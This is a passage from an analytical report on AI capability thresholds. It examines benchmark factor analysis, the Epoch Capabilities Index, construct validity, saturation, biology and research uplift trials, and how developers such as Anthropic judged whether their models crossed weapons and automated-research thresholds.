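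Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. According to Zhu, Burnell and colleagues found three among 29 models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. These counts depend partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. There is therefore no agreed list of basic abilities on which to base separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Separate thresholds may still be justified because the harms and safeguards differ.

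### Why scores rise together

Scores on different AI benchmarks could be correlated because newer models tend to be better at everything, and the abilities they measure may have nothing else in common. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Among children of the same age, the correlation mostly disappears.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. After adjusting every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This fall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Still, one factor remained dominant, so the common trend over time probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

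Kearns (2025) makes a similar point about size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Ordinary factor analysis of OpenLLM Leaderboard results yields one dominant factor, which Kearns considers little more than a stand-in for the number of weights in a model. Researchers who predict scores from model size, on the other hand, ignore measurement error, and the abilities they extract fit the particular benchmarks too closely.

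Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where an AI system's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some error. This removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for the complexity of each statistical model. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

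The abilities therefore still tend somewhat to occur together, even among models of similar size. This pattern is better evidence for a stable property cluster than the raw correlations, because it is less likely to vanish when someone builds a small model with the skills of a large one. On Slater's account, the cluster would also have to survive changes in training data and methods. A leaderboard can't establish that while most developers train their models in similar ways.

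### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains so much, researchers can reasonably summarise a model in one number. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula behind it:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. Epoch fits these values to a large collection of scores, which lets it compare models that have not all been run on the same benchmarks.

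When $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Models one, two and three units more capable score 73, 88 and 95 per cent, so each further unit adds less to the score. If a model's capability rises from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it, its score rises from 38 to 62 per cent when $\alpha_b$ is 1, and from 12 to 88 per cent when $\alpha_b$ is 4. A smooth improvement can therefore look like a jump on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard.

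The index treats capability as a single quantity, so, like perplexity, it can miss a model's unusual skill at laboratory protocols. It is better suited to showing which models are strong overall, and so perhaps which to test first.

It also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts this because it would mean that, on every benchmark, going from 22 to 37 per cent takes as much extra capability as going from 88 to 95 per cent. Without the assumption, the scores show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

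This weakens any search for levels, because a gap depends on the distances between scores. Suppose four models have index values of 140, 142, 150 and 152, with an apparent gap between the second and third. If only the order is reliable, we could equally assign them 140, 145, 150 and 155, which removes the gap. We can't determine which values are right from statistics on the scores alone.

Lewis gives an example using METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that an AI model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If each extra hour were an equal step in capability, Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a scale that counts doublings, the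 advance is only about one and a quarter steps.

Claims about acceleration also require a scale with equal steps. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one such claim, a 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated from Anthropic's scores. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to separate the current best models. A steady rise in the index could therefore partly reflect how quickly benchmarks get harder.

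A threshold can be applied using only the order of models' scores. For example, a policy could require safeguards for any model at least as capable as a particular reference model. Assessors could then reach the same verdict whether the scale counted hours or doublings, although somebody would still have to choose the reference model.

### Three accounts of construct validity

All of this assumes that the benchmarks measure something worth measuring. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Zhu cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 AI benchmarks, only 53 per cent of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

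Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what such evidence should consist of. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts, which would require different evidence from a developer. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of written questions about failed experiments, and the developer wants to know whether the model has reached a threshold for guiding novices through laboratory work.

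On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. The developer would need to find the mechanism in the model that produces good laboratory guidance, show that changing it changes the score, and find out how strong it must be before novices succeed. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as addition or talking about the Golden Gate Bridge, but have had much less success with broad abilities such as reasoning.

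Freiesleben therefore thinks the causal account is too demanding at present. If researchers could meet its requirements, they would know a property that causes the others, which is much of what Khalidi requires of a natural kind. A threshold could then refer to that property directly.

Freiesleben prefers the network account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to things we can observe, without assuming that the ability exists as a separate thing inside the model. Researchers write down these relations before they build the test. If the test measures how well a model guides laboratory work, they might expect scores to rise with skill at planning experiments, to be only weakly related to skill at translating poetry, and to predict how far beginners get with the model's help. The test gains validity as results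 confirm these expectations.

To show that the threshold had been reached, the developer would also need to link a score of 80 per cent to actual success by novices. Borsboom objects that networks in psychology are rarely detailed enough to pick out one attribute. Freiesleben answers that researchers can build richer networks for AI models because they can give the same model many more tests than the same person. Freiesleben's starting point is less secure, because it would be a theory of human abilities, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI models.

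Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed an argument-based account, in which validity belongs to a particular use of a score. The developer would state and support every step from the score to the decision. It would have to argue that the questions cover the failures novices meet, that the model hadn't seen the answers in training, that it does as well with a real novice as on the written test, and that novices can follow its advice. Because Messick also includes the consequences of using a test, the developer would have to address the harm a wrong verdict could do.

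Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives little help in saying what an ability is. This is a serious problem for a word like "reasoning", but less so for a capability threshold, because the policy already specifies what the test result is for. The argument-based account seems the best fit for a decision about safeguards, with a network to support the argument's steps about related abilities. Freiesleben also reports the view that the accounts complement one another.

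Inferring practical ability from a benchmark can produce large errors. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, both at an 80 per cent success rate. The inferred figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The index could still rank models correctly, but the conversion from index scores to task lengths seems to be wrong by a large factor, which would matter to a developer using it to decide whether a model could do a month of research unaided.

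### Sudden jumps

Even if models don't fall into separate groups, abilities might appear abruptly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, a threshold could mark the point where they appeared.

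Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 70 per cent of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 35 per cent when per-digit accuracy is 90 per cent, and to 82 per cent when it is 98 per cent. Accepting only perfect answers therefore makes an ability seem to appear suddenly, when giving credit for each digit would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and his colleagues also showed that larger test sets could reveal some success in models that had seemed to have none.

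Kearns gives this conflict as one reason not to equate a benchmark score with an ability. Strict scoring still reflects the danger better than partial credit when every stage has to succeed, as in the ten-stage project described earlier. The 2023 reply undermines the claim that such abilities appear suddenly in models, but it doesn't show that their effects in the world are gradual.

It also does not show that every jump comes from the scoring. A jump would be much better evidence of a real boundary if it appeared under several reasonable scoring methods, on a test large enough to detect rare successes, and in many versions of a model saved close together during training.

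Recent studies check more carefully for such distortions. Zhu found that most models scored near zero on some benchmarks, such as a set of frontier physics problems, while a few did much better. A histogram of those scores could make the few look like a separate class. Zhu repeated the factor analysis after stretching the ends of the percentage scales, and again using only the rank of each score. The main factor's share rose from 74.5 to over 90 per cent both times, so the original scales do not explain why one factor dominates.

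Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a range of task lengths where METR's measure can itself create the appearance of a jump. The original calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It was close to linear for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes.

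A model that improves smoothly will therefore pass through that range quickly. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If a policy had put a threshold at 10 minutes, a tiny difference in ability or a little noise in the test could have moved a model from well below it to well above it. The apparent leap would come from how human time relates to difficulty for AI, not from a large difference between the models.

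### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Zhu, Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of a sample of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

The formula behind the Epoch index shows why this happens before models reach 100 per cent. On a test of 100 questions with $\alpha_b$ equal to 1, a model expected to score 97 per cent and one expected to score 99 are 1.1 units of capability apart. Their scores should differ by 2 points, but chance alone would typically change that difference by about 2 points. In the middle of the scale, the same gap in capability would separate scores of 50 and 75 per cent, a difference nearly four times the typical effect of chance there.

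In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that its set of software tasks was nearly saturated. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a threshold had been set at a working week of 40 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model was above or below it. The set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to guess how long a human would take.

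Saturation also makes results depend more on how analysts process them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model came close to saturating the tasks when tested without writing out its reasoning, so testers could place its horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

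Harder tasks help to separate models again, but someone still has to find out how long those tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of 30 hours might have a true one of 13 or 69. Time horizons are therefore a better basis for a threshold on the pace of progress than for one at a fixed level of ability, unless the human testers on the harder tasks were also more skilled, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that they were.

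METR published its own update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

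This unevenness is compatible with a single dominant factor. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, so even if every model is better at coding than at judgment, the strongest model can still be the best at both. But the unevenness matters for the automated research threshold, because people might still have to choose the research questions.

One of the new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. If they counted only useful evaluations, every model would score zero, and the task would separate the models no better than a saturated test does. The first success would then look like a sudden jump, even if the designs had been improving steadily for months. To tell a jump from steady improvement, METR would have to grade the failed designs as well.

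## Controlled trials of what models add to human skill

Benchmarks test models by themselves, but the biological thresholds mostly concern what people can do with a model's help. The most direct way to measure that help is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do. Developers usually call this an uplift study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates, or whether the model helped or hindered.

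### How an uplift trial works

A randomised trial assigns access to the model by chance. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all choose the model, and they would probably have done better even without it.

Randomised trials can still be biased if people decline to take part or withhold certain tasks. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower in early 2025, and it began a larger trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers then refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. One developer quoted by METR (2026) admitted holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and Becker and colleagues consider its results unreliable.

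The comparison group in a biology trial usually has the internet but no language model. Anthropic chose this baseline because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The baseline is getting harder to maintain because search engines now include AI answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that these answers can reach the control group.

Researchers can also use an older model as the baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, people spent up to eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not what either would add for someone working without AI.

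The choice of participants matters as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that set minimum and maximum levels of expertise. In chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. A trained chemist might do well with or without the model, which would hide its effect on beginners.

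No trial can recruit the people a threshold is about. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies will use college students, who tend to be highly motivated and already know how to use AI.

### The biology trials

The early trials were small and graded written plans. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation trial with 15 teams and the models available in summer 2023. The trial found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model.

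Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, that people who used its Claude 4 models got "much higher scores" and had substantially fewer critical failures. In a group of eight, however, one participant who scores 40 points more than expected raises the group's average by five.

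Newer models have done better still in Anthropic's trials. *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those made with Opus 4.6.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work rather than planning, in the largest trial of this kind so far. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked for eight weeks, without help from staff, on five harmless tasks modeled on the steps of making a virus. Three of these were core tasks, and the main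 measure of success was finishing all three.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Finished cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Finished cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

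The main result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models were useless, though it counts against a very large effect.

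The team added the analysis in the bottom row of the table afterwards, to make better use of the data. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A policy that counts only finished work leaves out this partial progress, but someone who has nearly succeeded may need only a little more help from the next model.

The trial also measured how well beginners use models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one. More experienced users might have benefited more from the same models.

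Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in work done on a computer. Their 57 novices tackled eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and could use many of the same models as in the laboratory trial. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to about 17 per cent with them, a factor of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The study was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

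Experts without AI attempted four of the eight sets, and novices with models outscored them on three of those. If danger is defined by whether a model can replace expertise, these results come close to crossing the threshold, at least for written problems. But the models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so a model could not help by finding it. A mistake in the instructions also affected that task.

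### How much help is significant

The Frontier Model Forum notes that all its members' biological thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that each developer has to judge how much that is. A trial can estimate the size of an effect, but it can't determine whether that effect is large enough to count.

Suppose 400 novices attempt a harmless practice project, half of them with a model. Fourteen of the 200 with the model succeed (7 per cent), compared with four of the 200 without it (2 per cent). Whether the model "significantly helps" depends on what the phrase means.

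| Reading of "significantly help" | Trial result | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate at least triples | It rises 3.5 times | Yes |
| The success rate rises by at least 15 percentage points | It rises by 5 points | No |
| The difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level | Chance alone would produce so large a gap about 3 per cent of the time | Yes |

The tripling rule is better suited to cases where many people will try to cause harm, because multiplying even a small success rate then leads to many more successes, while the 15-point rule is better suited to the concern that the typical novice will become competent.

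Statistical significance is the worst of the three as a threshold, because it depends on the size of the trial. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce a gap that large about 17 per cent of the time, and the model would fall below the threshold. A developer could stay below it by running small trials.

Amazon's framework partly avoids this by requiring an effect to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It separately assesses whether a model teaches as well as an experienced instructor with a doctorate. In Amazon's trial, the model sometimes gave expert-level instruction on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Whether the model had crossed the threshold in the other three areas therefore depends on which criterion defines it.

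They also distinguished between writing a plan from scratch and improving an existing one. One group used the model from the start, one never used it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. A model might pass the threshold for one kind of help and not the other, so a policy would have to specify which kind its threshold covers.

### Research skill and TasteVal

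The automated research threshold is different because part of it concerns AI that replaces people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model worked in place of an expert, and the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study does not measure how much a model helps a person.

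The test measures what researchers call taste, here meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. To separate taste from programming skill, humans and models both described their experiments to the same AI coding assistant, which ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The figure is a ratio of computing time:

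$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If the expert needed 40 hours, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would need about 17. The "expert" is the best of at least two people who tried each task, so a comparison with the average expert would have favoured the model more. The interval is so wide because the 2.3 is an average over tasks whose multipliers often differ by factors of ten or more. The average covers only seven of the eight tasks because Opus 5.5 refused the other one, but scoring everyone on those seven barely changed the result.

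Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 does not mean that it does research 2.3 times as fast as a person, or that its final results are 2.3 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every researcher the problem, so they did not test skill at choosing problems. They also gave a clear score for each attempt, which real research often lacks. When they withheld the scoring from two earlier models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by roughly half, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

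They also classified how original the models' submissions were and found that none introduced a component unknown in the literature. None of the human submissions did either. The tasks may not have called for invention, in which case the results can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

A gain in one part of research need not carry over to the whole. METR (2026) models this for a researcher who divides their time between coding and everything else:

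$$U = \left[\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $U$ is how many times more the researcher gets done, $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI, $g$ is how many times faster AI makes coding, and $\sigma$ is how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. Suppose coding took half the time and AI makes it five times faster. The researcher then gets 3 times as much done if $\sigma$ is 2, but only 1.9 times as much if $\sigma$ is 0.5, because the other work limits output. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tries a range. Even a trial that measured the speed of coding perfectly would therefore not settle whether research output had doubled.

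### Results that arrive late

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, writes in a post for METR (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. Participants could use some of these, but they got one, Claude Opus 4.1, only in the final week. Righetti writes that such a trial takes many weeks, while companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it.

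By September 2026, Anthropic already treated several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds and was asking whether models could stand in for experts, according to MCNAIR's review of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Righetti expects trials that measure how much models help experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

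Other fields have the same problem. The Center for Global Development points out that a trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, and the model may no longer be available by then.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. If a trial showed that a released model needed stronger safeguards, its developer could add them. This would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the weights. The proposal also assumes that a few months of extra risk is tolerable.

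### Whether findings carry over

Righetti's proposal depends on projectibility, because developers would use a trial's findings on one set of models to interpret test scores for the next. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but the laboratory trial, which included o3, found no clear effect on finished work.

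The two novice studies used many of the same models, but their findings don't match well. Accuracy on written problems rose by a factor of about 3.4, while the best estimate for a typical laboratory task was a factor of 1.4. The intervals overlap slightly, since the low end for written problems corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 and the high end for the laboratory is 2.6. Still, if "able to help novices" named a single kind of model, we would expect the help models give with one sort of biological work to better predict the help they give with another.

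The direction of an effect seems to carry over from one model to the next better than its size does. In Anthropic's trials, people using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors than people using Opus 4.6. We would expect this if helpfulness were a matter of degree, with no boundary between the two models.

TasteVal is more informative on this point because it covers 20 models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The two models lost a similar proportion, although the first had been slightly ahead of the experts and the second far behind. The finding projects across the line at human performance, so it does not support treating the models above that line as a separate kind.

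In the same data, the best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. But the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' and ignoring computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So whether there was a turning point depends on the measure, as with the apparent jumps in benchmark scores.

Researchers could test for a boundary directly with an uplift trial that gives several groups the same task and each group a different model. If there were a real division near the threshold, success rates would be similar among models on the same side of it and very different between the two sides. Righetti says that adding a model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there, but each model would need its own group. With 200 people per group, as in the practice project above, six models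 and a control group would take 1,400 people, about nine times as many as the laboratory trial had.

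## How companies have decided whether a threshold was crossed

No developer has waited for a trial of that size before releasing a model. Developers have relied on weaker evidence, and in several cases they added safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the classifiers, access controls and security measures it had reserved for models that crossed its weapons threshold. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

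OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level below its critical level for such weapons, and took precautions. OpenAI extended its approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

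These decisions make sense if leaving out necessary safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is past the threshold, $L$ the loss from leaving it unprotected if it is, and $C$ the cost of protecting it if it is not. Adding safeguards is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $L$ is 20 times $C$, a developer should add safeguards whenever it thinks the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is above about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore treat a model as past the threshold while believing that the model probably isn't.

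In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the tests that are quick and easy to run. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either.

Failing a test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even when passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can guide novices through making a weapon, and that 98 per cent of models that can do this pass a written test, but so do 70 per cent of those that can't. If the new model fails, the chance that it has this ability drops from 20 per cent to below 2. If it passes, the chance rises only to 26 per cent.

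A 26 per cent chance is well above the 5 per cent at which the developer in the example should act. But a company that thought $L$ was only twice $C$ would act only above 33 per cent, so it could accept the same evidence and do nothing. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of problem when it said its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

The threshold could have a sharp boundary despite the zone of ambiguity. A written test could fail to find that boundary, and a better test would then end the uncertainty. But if the uncertainty exists because nobody has said how much help counts as "significant", better tests would measure the help more precisely without settling whether the threshold was crossed.

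By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that one of its models had passed the company's first weapons threshold but not the next, which concerns the ability to replace rare experts. It states this view "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of that model with different safeguards. Anthropic's doubt had moved from the first threshold to the second. We would expect this if ability rose gradually, but poor tests could produce the same pattern.

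### The research threshold before August 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated research. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The policy required a written case about misalignment risks only for models that crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed it. For this reporting requirement, the company had in effect replaced the threshold with a comparison to Opus 4.5, which is easier to judge.

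In a risk report from the same month, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

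In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success. This was fairly good evidence that AI could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers, and the dispute later in the year was mostly about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

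### From August to November

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines double the rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's illustration, described earlier, that means an 81-fold improvement in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times. Since $27 = 3^3$, algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double.

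Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two, so the threshold had not been met. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before.

The same risk report includes a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, in which the models try to find the causes of problems that staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

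Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its filings for investors. In late October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

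METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A day later, Cotra (2026) used this assessment to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

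In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the automated research assessment under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The results Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November come from public models, so they can't confirm or refute a forecast about Anthropic's unreleased models.

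### A pace close to two

The people with the most access to the evidence disagreed more about how to describe the pace in July than about the pace itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic publicly called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

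METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company working at 1.97 times its old pace makes two years of progress in one year and about five and a half days. The policy treats that company differently from one that needs exactly a year, but a reader judging the danger has little reason to distinguish between them.

The October estimate was less precise. METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table converts the estimates into yearly improvement using the policy's ninefold baseline. This conversion assumes that each one-point gain on the index corresponds to multiplying effective scale by the same factor, which is uncertain.

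| Estimate | Pace compared with normal | Improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest of its alternative analyses | 1.1 | 11 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 times |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | 65 times |
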